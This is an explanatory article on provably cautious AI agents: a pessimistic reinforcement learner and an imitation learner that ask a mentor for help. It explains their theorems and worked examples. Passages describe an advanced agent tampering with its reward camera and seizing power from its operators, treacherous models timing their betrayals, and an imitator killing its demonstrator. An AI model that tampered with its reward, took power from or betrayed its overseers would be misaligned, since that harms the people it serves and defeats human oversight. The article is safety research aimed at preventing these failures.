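# Pessimistic AI agents that ask for help: can they be both provably safe and competitive?

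## Why an agent might assume the worst and ask for help

A pessimistic agent, as the AI researchers Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter use the term, is an artificial agent that judges each plan by the worst result that any plausible account of the world predicts for it. Such an agent avoids anything new, so a trusted human chooses for it when it is unsure. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed a reinforcement learner that judges plans this way. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an imitation learner that asks for help when its models disagree. Both are idealised agents, defined mathematically and accompanied by proofs, and nobody could run either as a program at scale.

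If designers could list every bad outcome, they could program an agent to avoid each one, but in a complex environment they can't. When Cohen and Hutter wrote their 2020 paper, they knew of no general method for avoiding failures that nobody had thought of. Letting the agent repeat only what a human has already done in the same situation doesn't solve the problem, because in a complex environment exactly the same situation almost never comes back, and in a changing one an action that was safe last year may not be safe now.

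### A pump with two levers

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, without knowing at the start how its actions affect reward. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* gives the example of the pathologist William Thompson, who asked in 1933 how to assign two untested treatments to a line of patients. Imitation learning does not use reward. The agent watches a demonstrator and tries to pick actions with the same probabilities as the demonstrator does.

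The rest of this section uses a small invented example. An agent runs a pump with two levers. Each minute it pulls one of them, and a meter reports a reward between 0 and 1. The human operators have only ever pulled the left lever, and nobody has touched the right one.

The agent's beliefs consist of world-models, which are hypotheses that give the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened and the action taken. Suppose the agent has three. Each starts with a prior weight, which is its probability before the agent sees any data. After each pull, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and the result is called the posterior weight.

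| World-model | Left lever | Right lever | Prior weight | Posterior after ten left pulls, each paying 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | always pays 0.5 | always pays 1 | 0.6 | 0.857 |
| Trap | always pays 0.5 | breaks the pump; reward is 0 forever | 0.1 | 0.143 |
| Flaky | pays 0.5 or 0.25, at even odds | pays 0, breaks nothing | 0.3 | 0.0004 |

Ten pulls are enough to all but eliminate the flaky model, which gave that run of rewards a probability of 1 in 1,024.

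To compare plans, the agent needs a single number for a stream of future rewards. Cohen and Hutter use the discounted value, (1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …), averaged over what a world-model predicts. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the next reward has a weight of 0.1, the one after it 0.09, and all rewards after the 44th together have a weight of about 0.01. The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights sum to 1, so a steady reward of 0.5 has a value of 0.5.

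Pulling the right lever forever is worth 1 under the bonus model and 0 under the other two, so its average value after the ten pulls is 0.857. An ordinary Bayesian agent maximises this average, so it pulls the right lever even though it assigns a probability of one in seven to permanent ruin.

All this requires one of the three models to be true, an assumption called realizability. If the right lever works for a year and then floods the building, no amount of data will lead this agent to the truth, because none of its models describes that. Cohen and Hutter assume realizability too, but they allow infinitely many world-models, for instance every one that a computer program could express. That makes the assumption much easier to accept, but it also means they can't guarantee that anyone could compute the posterior.

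### Why caution and learning conflict

In the trap model, the right lever leads into a trap, a situation from which no later action can recover. The table shows that the ten pulls nearly ruled out the flaky model but left the bonus model six times as probable as the trap model, the same ratio as before. Even a million more left pulls would not change that ratio, because both models predict them equally well. Someone has to pull the right lever to find out what it does, and if the trap model is true, nothing done afterward can undo the result.

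This rules out the kind of guarantee that learning theorists usually want. Jan Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines regret as the expected reward an agent forfeits over m steps by not following the best informed policy. A class of problems counts as learnable if some algorithm guarantees that regret grows more slowly than m, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. In the pump example, an agent that never touches the right lever loses 0.5 a minute, or 0.5m in total, if the bonus model is true. An agent that pulls it at once also loses 0.5m if the trap model is true. Tossing a fair coin at the start gives an expected loss of 0.25m under either model, which still grows in proportion to m. Leike gives a starker example from a 2005 book by Hutter, in which one action leads to reward 1 forever and the other to reward 0 forever, and a second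 world has the two swapped. Whichever action the agent takes first, it gets reward 0 forever in one of the worlds.

Most research avoids the problem of irreversible errors through its assumptions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) groups approaches by what they assume. The most common assumption is that every error is recoverable, because the agent gets periodic resets or can reach any state from any other. Other work assumes the agent has enough prior knowledge to avoid irreversible errors. The least common approach is to give the agent outside help, and the paper places Cohen and Hutter's work in this group.

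Help changes the problem partly by changing the benchmark for regret. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, the human or trusted policy that acts when the agent asks for help. If the operators never pull the right lever, an agent that never pulls it has no regret in this sense, even if it misses a large reward. But access to help is not enough by itself. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that in general an algorithm either keeps querying the mentor or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They avoid this by assuming that the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable when there is no risk of catastrophe. That result covers only avoiding catastrophe, and the 2025 paper extends it to earning high reward. If knowledge carries over between similar states, which the earlier work also assumes, both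 regret and the number of queries grow more slowly than time.

### Trying everything

Perhaps regret is too strict a standard. A less strict one is asymptotic optimality, which Lattimore and Hutter define in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). In its strong form, the value of the agent's policy must converge to the best value attainable from the agent's current situation, in every environment under consideration. Past mistakes don't count, so an agent that has walked into an inescapable "hell" still meets the standard, since nothing it could do there would be any better.

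Even this is ruinous, as *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows for agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. The paper assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action whose value approaches the maximum. Under that assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to bring its destruction about, which the paper calls incapacitation. The term fits an advanced agent in the real world, where almost any real power to act includes the power to destroy oneself.

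The proof relies on a lemma called "Try Everything". Suppose an agent has tried some procedure a thousand times without benefit. There is a computable world that matches everything the agent has seen and in which the 1,001st attempt brings maximal reward forever. To be optimal in that world, the agent must eventually make that attempt, and since the two worlds look identical until then, it must make the attempt in this one too. The same is true of every later attempt, so the agent repeats every computable procedure infinitely often, in every recognisable circumstance that keeps recurring. If one of these procedures carries even a 1% risk of destruction each time, the agent's chance of surviving a thousand attempts is about 4 in 100,000, and that chance approaches zero as the attempts continue.

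The theorem gives no date for the disaster, and it covers only agents that refuse to rule out any computable world in advance. An agent that rules some out can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example that fits the pump well. The left lever pays 0.5, while the right lever pays 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with even odds that the date never comes. At the start, a plan that includes one try of the right lever is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for leaving it alone. After a failed try at step 100, the agent is 102/103 sure that the right lever will never pay. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so a Bayesian agent sensibly gives up, though it may be wrong and never learn that it was. One of the authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out.

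With optimality in every environment ruled out, the paper proposes the mentor's performance as the standard instead. Its agent, Mentee, leaves all exploration to the mentor. Having a mentor choose actions also has an advantage over having a supervisor veto them, because a human may fail to recognise a long, unfamiliar sequence of actions as dangerous and yet be very unlikely to take it by accident when acting alone.

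Cohen also wants cautious agents because sufficiently advanced reinforcement learners would probably have both an incentive and the ability to interfere with the source of their reward (*Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, 2023). The Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is, and a camera that relays the number to the agent as reward. Two world-models fit the past equally well: reward is the number on the box, or reward is the number the camera sees. The agent could test them by holding a sheet of paper between the box and the camera, and would find that the camera model is right. The surest way to keep a high number in front of the camera is then to take power from anyone who might interfere. The argument depends on several assumptions, including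 that the agent plans far ahead, that it loses little by experimenting, and that it does not find the camera model far less plausible from the start. Cohen thinks the last assumption would fail for a chess program, because "reward comes from winning" is so much simpler than a model containing the Earth and a computer. A pessimistic agent has a reason not to run the experiment, because while the box model remains plausible, the worst case of tampering is a low reward from displeased operators. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as an informal argument. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne discuss both risk aversion and imitation learning as responses in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), and in the interview Cohen says he would rather people stuck to imitation.

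### Learning on the job

An agent that only imitates is also at risk, because its own actions can cause distribution shift, which means that it faces situations unlike those it learned from. A program that labels photographs has no influence over which photographs arrive, so its makers can finish training it before they deploy it. But suppose an imitator learns to run the pump from recordings of careful operators. If it makes one wrong pull, the pump overheats. The recordings contain no overheated pumps, so the imitator has to guess what to do, and a bad guess takes it further from anything it has seen.

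Roboticists call this problem compounding errors. The standard remedy, as *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it, is DAgger, which involves running the learned policy, asking the expert what to do in the states the policy reached, adding the answers to the training data, and training again. In a result that Cohen and colleagues review, an imitator that errs at a rate ε in situations the demonstrator reaches has an error bound of T²ε in the situations it reaches itself, where T is the length of an episode. Episodes ten times as long therefore make the bound a hundred times as large. A better training scheme cuts the bound to Tε if mistakes are approximately recoverable.

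These guarantees all require an environment that restarts. A driving program, for example, would need a new car after every crash. A sufficiently accurate simulator can replace restarts, but Cohen and colleagues doubt that anyone could simulate, say, a software company's clients to train an imitation sales representative. Their imitator therefore never finishes training. It can always query the demonstrator, but becomes less likely to do so as it learns.

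### What "competitive" can mean

Cohen and Hutter prove that their reinforcement learner does at least as well as its mentor in the limit of infinite time. The strength of this guarantee depends entirely on how good the mentor is. If the pump's mentor always pulls the left lever, for example, an agent needs to earn 0.5 a minute to match it.

Matching an agent without the caution is much harder. If the bonus model is true, this means earning 1 a minute, and an agent that rightly feared the trap will not get there without help. Asymptotic optimality would be the natural guarantee to aim for, but aiming for it gets agents destroyed. Cohen and Hutter instead argue informally. They suspect that people very often overlook patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, and that a fairly pessimistic agent could outperform them by exploiting these patterns. That would make the agent better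 than many mentors, but it would not show how far the agent trails a bolder one that happens to survive.

An agent can also be competitive in the sense that it needs only a practical amount of computing and human time. Cohen and Hutter say they gave up tractability to get their safety result, and they hope for workable approximations. They show that the probability of a query goes to zero, but not how soon it becomes small, so an agent could satisfy their theorem and still call the pump's operators every few minutes for a century.

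## A reinforcement learner that plans for the worst plausible case

At every step, Cohen and Hutter's reinforcement learner works out which plan it would follow on its own, then decides whether to follow that plan or let the mentor choose the action. The pessimism level β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how cautious the agent is. Cohen and Hutter call an agent with β = 0.95 "95% pessimistic".

### Choosing a plan

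The agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight. Starting with the most probable, it collects models until their weights add up to more than β, and it ignores the rest. For every policy, meaning every complete rule for choosing actions from now on, it calculates the discounted value under each collected model and takes the lowest as the policy's worst-case value. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value. After the next observation, it updates the weights and repeats the process.

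Suppose an agent has three world-models and two options, a familiar action and a new one. The values in this table cover each action and everything that follows from it.

| World-model | Posterior weight | Familiar action | New action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0 |

At β = 0.95, the agent needs to consider only models A and B, because their weights add up to 0.97. The new action is worth at least 0.8 under both, so the agent takes it. At β = 0.98, the agent has to include model C, which lowers the worst-case value of the new action to 0, so the agent stays with the familiar one. An ordinary Bayesian agent would take the new action in either case, because the action's average value is 0.866.

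The worst model can differ from plan to plan, as Cohen explained on Hear This Idea. The agent therefore plans as if an adversary chose the world after seeing the plan, but the adversary can choose only a model that the agent still considers plausible. Without this restriction, an agent with a rich enough set of models would always have to consider a world where every action yields zero reward from then on, so it could never prefer one plan to another.

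In the pump example, the bonus model has a weight of 0.857 after ten pulls of the left lever. If β is any higher than that, the agent also considers the trap model and therefore avoids the right lever.

### When the agent asks

An agent that only planned this way might never learn what unfamiliar actions do. The pessimistic agent therefore also has a set of mentor-models, which are policies the mentor might be following. It updates their weights only when the mentor acts.

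To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, with probabilities equal to their posterior weights. It then calculates what the drawn mentor would earn in the drawn world. If that exceeds the agent's own worst-case value plus positive noise (for example, uniform between 0 and 2), the agent queries the mentor. Sampling models from the posterior in this way goes back to Thompson's 1933 paper on comparing two treatments.

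In the example with β = 0.98, the agent's own worst-case value is 0.6. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.9 to a mentor-model that takes the familiar action and 0.1 to one that takes the new action. If it draws the first, it doesn't ask, because the mentor's value is also 0.6 and so can't exceed the agent's value plus noise. If it draws the second together with model A, the mentor's value is 0.3 higher than the agent's, and the noise is smaller than that 15% of the time. With model B the difference is 0.2 and the chance is 10%. The probability of a query is therefore 0.1 × (0.90 × 0.15 + 0.07 × 0.10) = 0.0142, or about one step in 70. If the mentor then takes the new action, the agent gets evidence about which model is right. If the mentor keeps choosing the familiar action, the agent gives less weight to the second mentor-model and asks less often.

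The agent also asks whenever its worst-case value is zero, which Cohen and Hutter call the zero condition. If model C gave every action a value of zero, including the familiar one, the agent with β = 0.98 would have a worst-case value of zero and would ask. The agent with β = 0.95 would ignore model C and act. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards never fall below some fixed positive amount, and they prove that the zero condition then occurs only finitely many times, with probability 1.

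### Matching the mentor in the long run

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy in the true world eventually stays above the mentor's value minus any margin, however small (Corollary 6). They also prove that the probability that the agent queries the mentor goes to zero (Corollary 7). Both results hold for every β between 0 and 1, provided that the agent's hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's real policy.

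The proof of Corollary 6 is by contradiction. Any world-model whose posterior weight does not vanish must eventually predict the results of the agent's actual behaviour correctly, so the agent's worst-case estimate of its own policy becomes accurate. Suppose the mentor's policy were still better by a fixed margin infinitely often. The true world-model and the true mentor-model both keep some weight, so the agent would keep sampling them and asking for help at those times. From the answers it would learn what the next k steps of the mentor's behaviour lead to, for any k. If those steps gave the mentor its advantage, the agent would copy them, so the advantage must come later. But all rewards more than k steps away have a combined weight of only γ^k, which for large k is too small to account for the margin.

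These results hold only in the limit. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds, and *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) later proved such bounds for a redesigned agent. The queries may also never stop, even though their probability goes to zero. For example, if the probability at step t were 1 divided by the square root of t, the agent would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and 63,000 times in the first billion.

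Corollary 6, like asymptotic optimality, doesn't count past mistakes, so an agent that has wrecked the pump does as well as a mentor who takes over the same wrecked pump. Both corollaries hold even for an agent with β = 0.01, so proving safety requires a separate theorem.

### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result, Theorem 11, concerns events that have never happened. Formally, an event is a set of histories that each end with an action, and it happens when an action completes one of those histories. "Someone pulls the right lever" is an event. Cohen gave a more serious example, "Everyone is probably about to be dead," in the February 2020 post that announced the design.

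For an event E, the theorem bounds the probability that the agent is ever the first to make E happen:

probability of failure ≤ (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

Here μ is the true world and w(μ) is its prior weight. The constant c_E is the prior weight of an imaginary copy of μ, divided by w(μ). This copy behaves exactly like μ until E happens, and then gives zero reward forever.

The proof relies on the copy and the truth predicting the same data until E happens, which keeps the ratio of their weights at c_E. If the copy's weight exceeds 1 − β, the agent can't reach a total weight above β without it, so it has to include the copy in its worst case. Any plan that begins by causing E then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent prefers another plan if one has a worst-case value above zero, and otherwise asks the mentor.

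Misleading data could still lower the true world's weight, and the copy's weight with it, but Bayes' rule makes a large drop unlikely. The probability that the true world's weight ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. The bound follows from setting c to the factor by which this weight would have to fall for the agent to ignore the copy.

The pump example already contains such a copy. If the bonus model is true and E is "someone pulls the right lever", the copy is the trap model. Its prior weight is 0.1, so the bound is (1 − β)/0.1, which is 1% for β = 0.999 and 50% for β = 0.95. The bound can be very loose. At β = 0.95 the agent would never pull the right lever, because the trap model's weight never falls below 0.1 and so the other two models' combined weight never reaches 95%.

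In a complex world the weights would be far smaller. To illustrate, suppose w(μ) is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and c_E is 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand. To keep the probability of failure below 1%, 1 − β can be at most about 9 × 10⁻¹², so the agent can ignore only about nine trillionths of its posterior. Even these weights are too large for a complex world, because under the kind of prior that Ebtekar and Cohen use, which halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its description, 2⁻²⁰ is the weight of a world that 20 bits can describe.

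Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, then using the resulting posterior as the agent's prior. If this raises w(μ) to one half, 1 − β need only be about 5 × 10⁻⁶. But it can't raise c_E, because the truth and its copy predict the same data. It also can't separate the truth from models that differ from it only about actions the mentor never takes, as in the pump example.

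In Corollary 12, E is any action that the mentor has zero probability of choosing. The mentor never causes this event, so as β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes such an action goes to zero. This guarantee is weak if the mentor is a person who might press any button by accident, because then hardly any action has a probability of exactly zero. Corollary 14 shows that, with the same probability as in Theorem 11, no plan has a positive worst-case value once it causes E, so the agent has nothing to gain from causing it.

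### The limits of the safety guarantee

Theorem 11 covers only the first time an event happens. Suppose the operators once let the pump overheat and the meter kept reporting reward. That rules out the copy in which overheating ends all reward, so the agent may later overheat the pump if that looks worthwhile under its other models. "The pump overheats for the second time" is also an unprecedented event, but the copy for it is more complicated and would normally start with less weight.

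The theorem also covers only one event at a time. Cohen's thesis states the result for "any given novel event", and a β that is high enough for one event may be too low for a more complicated one. Designers need an upper limit on how much computing it takes to recognise the event, but they don't have to describe the event itself. Cohen and Hutter fix a budget of time and memory and let the agent consider every world-model that fits within it. The copy has to check for E at every step, so those checks must fit within the budget too. The true world must also fit, or the agent gives it no weight and the theorem no longer applies.

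Another gap comes from the definition of an event. Suppose pulling a lever makes the pump explode ten minutes later, and the designers define E as the explosion. The theorem doesn't forbid the pull, because the pull doesn't complete E. After the explosion, every action completes E, so the agent asks for help and the mentor formally causes E. The designers actually want to rule out actions that will probably lead to an explosion. Cohen points out that taking such an action is also an event, but that it may be too hard to compute to belong to the same class as E.

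The assumption that real rewards stay above zero matters less for safety. Cohen notes that only the performance results fail without it. Theorem 11 still holds, but the agent might never stop asking for help.

The mentor must be trustworthy, because the theorem limits only what the agent does on its own, not what the mentor does. The mentor may also have to take over in situations it would never have got into by itself. Ebtekar and Cohen raise this problem for their own agent, and say researchers still need to study how reliably mentors can avoid bad events in situations created by someone else's actions.

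### Can the agent beat its mentor?

Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that an imitation learner could also be expected to match its mentor while asking for help less and less. Their reinforcement learner is therefore worth the trouble only if it can do better than that.

Theorem 15 establishes that the agent outperforms the mentor in one toy case. The mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads pays 1 and tails pays 0.5, so the mentor earns 0.75 on average. Whatever β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, with probability 1. The proof relies on discounting. In the long run, the agent's value must be at least about 0.75 at every step, including when it is about to choose tails. If γ is 0.9, alternating between tails and heads, starting with tails, is worth only 0.737, because the larger reward in each pair comes second and is discounted more. The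 agent must therefore follow each tails with a surplus of heads before long. For γ = 0.9, the proof guarantees heads on only about 51% of steps.

The agent does not become indistinguishable from the mentor as β approaches 1. Cohen and Hutter had wondered whether it would, so they devised this case. In it, an observer isn't sure whether the actions come from a fair coin or one slightly biased towards heads. If the agent is in charge, then with probability 1 the observer will at some point become 99% certain of the bias, whereas this would probably never happen if the mentor tossed the coin every time.

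Together with Theorem 11, this implies that for β close enough to 1, the observer's verdict is sure to happen, but the agent almost certainly won't be the one that completes it. The theorem applies because the verdict is an event without precedent and is easy to compute from the numbers of heads and tails. The mentor completes the event with a fair toss, after the agent has already pushed the tally most of the way. Similarly, a mentor who would almost never cause a catastrophe when acting alone might still take the last step towards one from a position that the agent created.

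For more complex environments, Cohen and Hutter have only informal arguments. An agent with no pessimism plans with its single most probable model, and they expect it to do much better than people at most tasks. Unless performance drops suddenly as β rises, a somewhat pessimistic agent should still do modestly better than people. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that an X% pessimistic agent should act on any pattern it is more than X% certain of, given its observations. They suspect that people often overlook patterns that are 99% certain, which is an argument for a 99% pessimistic agent.

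But 99% pessimism is far below what the theorem seems to require. With the illustrative numbers above, even after practice has raised w(μ) to one half, β = 0.99 gives an upper bound of 20 on the probability of failure, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. At the β that lowers the bound to 1%, the rule of thumb covers only patterns that are about 99.9995% certain, and people probably miss far fewer of those. The agent might still be safe at 99%, since the bound can be loose, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

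Cohen wrote in his announcement that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting and is almost certainly less likely to exceed human performance, though he hadn't tried to prove that. He did not know how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. He thought a much lower β might be enough to stop the agent from seizing control of its reward, but this is an intuition about only one kind of catastrophe.

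Caution limits the agent partly because the agent can't tell good novelty from bad. A hypothetical copy of the true world in which all reward ends at step one million is as legitimate as one in which reward ends with a disaster. If the agent's worst case includes the first copy, the agent has to ask for help at step one million even if nothing is wrong. Ebtekar and Cohen admit that their agent has the same weakness and can't be the first to achieve superhuman results that its mentors can't reach. The coin-flip agent beats its mentor by choosing a familiar action more often, and a very pessimistic agent would have to improve mostly in that way.

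The alignment researcher Rohin Shah assessed the design for the Alignment Newsletter, in a comment on Cohen and Hutter's announcement. Shah thought people underrated the point that avoiding existential catastrophe may only require AI systems not to do drastic things in new situations. Uncertainty alone doesn't achieve this. Shah's example was an agent that meets a lava tile for the first time and is unsure what reward the tile gives. If its guesses average zero, the agent has no reason to avoid the lava unless it is also averse to risk.

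Shah doubted that a method with no knowledge of what people value could be both safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. Shah thought that if β were high enough to make people confident in the agent's safety, the agent might always defer to its mentor. Corollary 7 rules this out in the limit for any fixed β below 1, but the agent could still defer for longer than anyone would be willing to wait.

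## An imitation learner that asks when its models disagree

The imitator has no reward to maximise, so it can't judge plans by their worst-case value. Cohen and colleagues made it pessimistic about probabilities instead. It underestimates how likely the demonstrator is to take each action, and the leftover probability is its chance of asking for help. It doesn't need world-models, because it only has to predict the demonstrator's next action.

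### Acting on the lowest probability

The imitator maintains a set of models of the demonstrator, each of which assigns a probability to every action after any possible history. It updates the models' weights by Bayes' rule, but only when the demonstrator acts, because its own actions are not evidence about the demonstrator. At each step, it selects the models it considers plausible and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to that action.

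| Demonstrator model | Posterior weight | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Lowest probability | | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Here the imitator does A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.1, and it queries the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.2. It queries only because the models disagree, so if all three agreed that the demonstrator does A and B with probability 0.5 each, the imitator would do the same and never query.

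The caution threshold α determines which models the imitator keeps. The imitator ranks the models by weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. The third model has a tenth of the combined weight, so α = 0.05 keeps it and α = 0.2 drops it. Without that model, the imitator would do A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.2, and would ask half as often.

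The rule also protects against a treacherous model, which predicts correctly until a chosen moment and then predicts wrongly to cause harm. A model can do this because it can be any computer program, including one that simulates an agent with its own goals. Suppose such a model suddenly gives probability 1 to an action that the demonstrator would never take. The true model gives that action probability 0, and the treacherous model gives every other action probability 0, so the lowest probability for every action is 0. The imitator is then certain to ask, and the answer eliminates the treacherous model. This works only if the true model, or another that is right at that moment, is among the serious ones.

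### What the theorems guarantee

All the theorems assume realizability, which here means that the demonstrator's real policy is one of the models. The demonstrator may act at random and change over time, and the environment never has to restart. The set of models can be infinite, for example every policy that a program can compute in linear time.

Theorem 2 shows that the true model has at most an α/w probability of ever dropping out of the set of serious models, where w is its prior weight. If w is one in a million, setting α = 10⁻⁹ limits this probability to one in a thousand. But designers have to guess w, and the paper gives no general method for doing so.

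Koen Holtman described what can happen when α is too large, in a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), the post in which Cohen announced the paper. Suppose there are ten billion equally weighted models that have all predicted correctly so far. With α = 10⁻⁴, the imitator considers only 10,000 of them, so it probably leaves out the true model. If those 10,000 all recommend killing the demonstrator, the imitator does so without asking. Every later query returns no action because the demonstrator is dead, so the imitator learns to do nothing. With α = 10⁻¹¹, it would have considered all ten billion models and asked the demonstrator before acting.

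Theorem 1 limits the querying. If θₜ is the probability of a query at step t and |A| is the number of available actions, then

expected sum of θₜ³ over all time ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

Because the sum is finite, the query probability must shrink towards zero. This limit is weak, though, because the cubes add up to only about 2.6 even in the earlier example of endless queries, where the probability at step t is 1 divided by the square root of t. The third power arises because the imitator learns only from the queries it makes. Cohen and colleagues can bound the total squared disagreement between serious models on data that tests them, but the imitator gets such data only when it asks, which it does with probability θₜ, so the squared disagreement is multiplied by another θₜ.

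The bound also grows quickly as the true model becomes less probable. α has to be smaller than w, so halving w means halving α too, which makes the bound about 16 times as large. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and don't know whether a better rate is possible.

Theorem 5 is the main safety result. It holds if the environment and the demonstrator react the same way to an action regardless of who chose it. While the true model is among the serious models, no action is more than (1 + θₜ) times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator, so an action that the demonstrator would never take has probability zero. For example, suppose the second model in the table is the true one. The imitator does A by itself with probability 0.7, and the demonstrator does A after a query with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The total is 0.84, which is 1.2 times the demonstrator's probability of 0.7.

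If the query probability were 1% at each of 100 steps, a disaster could become at most 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times as likely. But Theorem 1 limits querying only on average, and a rare disaster might happen in exactly those histories where the imitator asks unusually often. Allowing for this weakens the result enormously. Let p be the probability that the demonstrator, acting alone, would cause the event within t steps, and let s be the bound from Theorem 1. When p is tiny, the limit on the imitator's probability is roughly

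t² × s / (ln(1/p))³

Because the rate is polylogarithmic, reducing p from 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ makes the limit only eight times smaller. Even for a tiny problem with two actions, 100 steps, w = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the limit doesn't fall below 1 until p is less than about 10⁻⁴⁶¹. The theorem also leaves out histories in which the true model is no longer among the serious models, so designers have to add α/w to the risk.

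Still, unlike the reinforcement learner's performance guarantees, these bounds apply at finite times. They also don't assume a limit on how bad an event can be. Earlier guarantees for imitators did, and under them a rise in an event's probability from one in a billion to 1% counts no more than a rise from 1% to 2%, even though people may have very good reasons for keeping the first event so rare.

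### A travel agency with fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a small simulation. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and recommends restaurants to three clients. For each recommendation, it makes four yes-or-no choices about whether the restaurant should have many vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and a photogenic look. The probability of a yes is 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for each of the 12 combinations of client and choice, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible demonstrator models.

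Clients quit if they get the wrong mix. A client quits once the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the right one. A client who always wants a Michelin-starred restaurant quits after a single recommendation without a star.

With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator averaged 486.75 queries (± 52.63) per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, and no client left. It queried on 1.5% of steps. But clients want a recommendation on only three steps in eight, and the imitator never needs to ask on the others, so the demonstrator handled about 4% of their requests. The absence of losses is encouraging but not conclusive, because if each of the 60 simulated clients had a 2% chance of leaving, there would still be about a 30% chance that none left.

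An example from these runs shows how cautious the imitator was. After 1,000 steps, the leading model gave one recommendation for the second client a probability of 2/9, and a rival model gave it 1/9. The rival was about four million times less probable than the leading model, but α was so small that the imitator still considered it. The imitator would therefore make that recommendation on its own with a probability of only 1/9.

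The theorems guarantee almost nothing about how often the imitator asks for help in this example. With 17 actions (16 possible recommendations and doing nothing) and equal prior weights, Theorem 1 bounds the sum of cubed query probabilities at about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but even an imitator that asked at every one of the 32,768 steps would have a sum of only 32,768. Theorem 2 gives a more useful guarantee, limiting the chance of losing the true model to about five in a billion.

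The observed figure is so much lower partly because the example is easy. Each model consists of 12 fixed probabilities, so ordinary recommendations soon show which models are wrong, and no model is treacherous. In harder cases designers could again let the human act alone at first, but this helps little if many wrong models match the truth almost all the time and each is wrong at a different moment.

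### How many queries could treacherous models force?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a similar case in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, before reading the paper. In his example, an imitator has N equally probable models of a demonstrator who never acts at random. Only one model is right, and the imitator faces N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. At all but one of these decisions, a single wrong model differs from the rest, which predict the correct action. At the remaining decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action and only the true model predicts the correct one. The imitator can't tell these situations apart, because in both one model differs from all the others, so to be safe it has to ask for help all N times. The true model's prior weight is 1/N, so the number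 of queries is inversely proportional to that weight.

Cohen agreed that no rule could do better in this case and that his own bound was worse. But he found the case preposterous as a description of the real world, because most wrong models fail early. If the imitator's first observation were a paragraph of text, he would expect at least half of the wrong models that outweigh the truth to have predicted something else. If each answer eliminates half the wrong models, 20 answers are enough to reduce a million models to one.

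Competent treacherous models would not fail early, but Cohen thought that many of them would still betray the imitator at the same especially valuable moments, so one query would expose them together. Spreading out their betrayals could help them as a group by exhausting the demonstrator's patience, but a single model gains nothing by choosing a worse moment. Christiano replied that a moment when a query is almost certain is not valuable at all, so a competent model would choose one when a query is less likely. Cohen answered that if α is small enough, a betrayal at any moment would lead to a query, because the betrayal itself creates the disagreement. A treacherous model could then succeed only if the operators tired of the questions and raised α.

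Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, sketched a rule that would make how much help the imitator requests depend on the malign models' prior weight. The rule assumes two possible actions and models that never predict at random. Designers must know that the malign models have a total prior weight of at most ε and that the true model has a prior weight of at least δ. They discard every model with a prior weight below δ. For each action, the imitator adds up the prior weights of the remaining models that predict it. If one action leads by more than ε, the imitator takes it, because that action would still lead without the malign models. The imitator also acts if all the remaining models agree. Otherwise, it asks for help.

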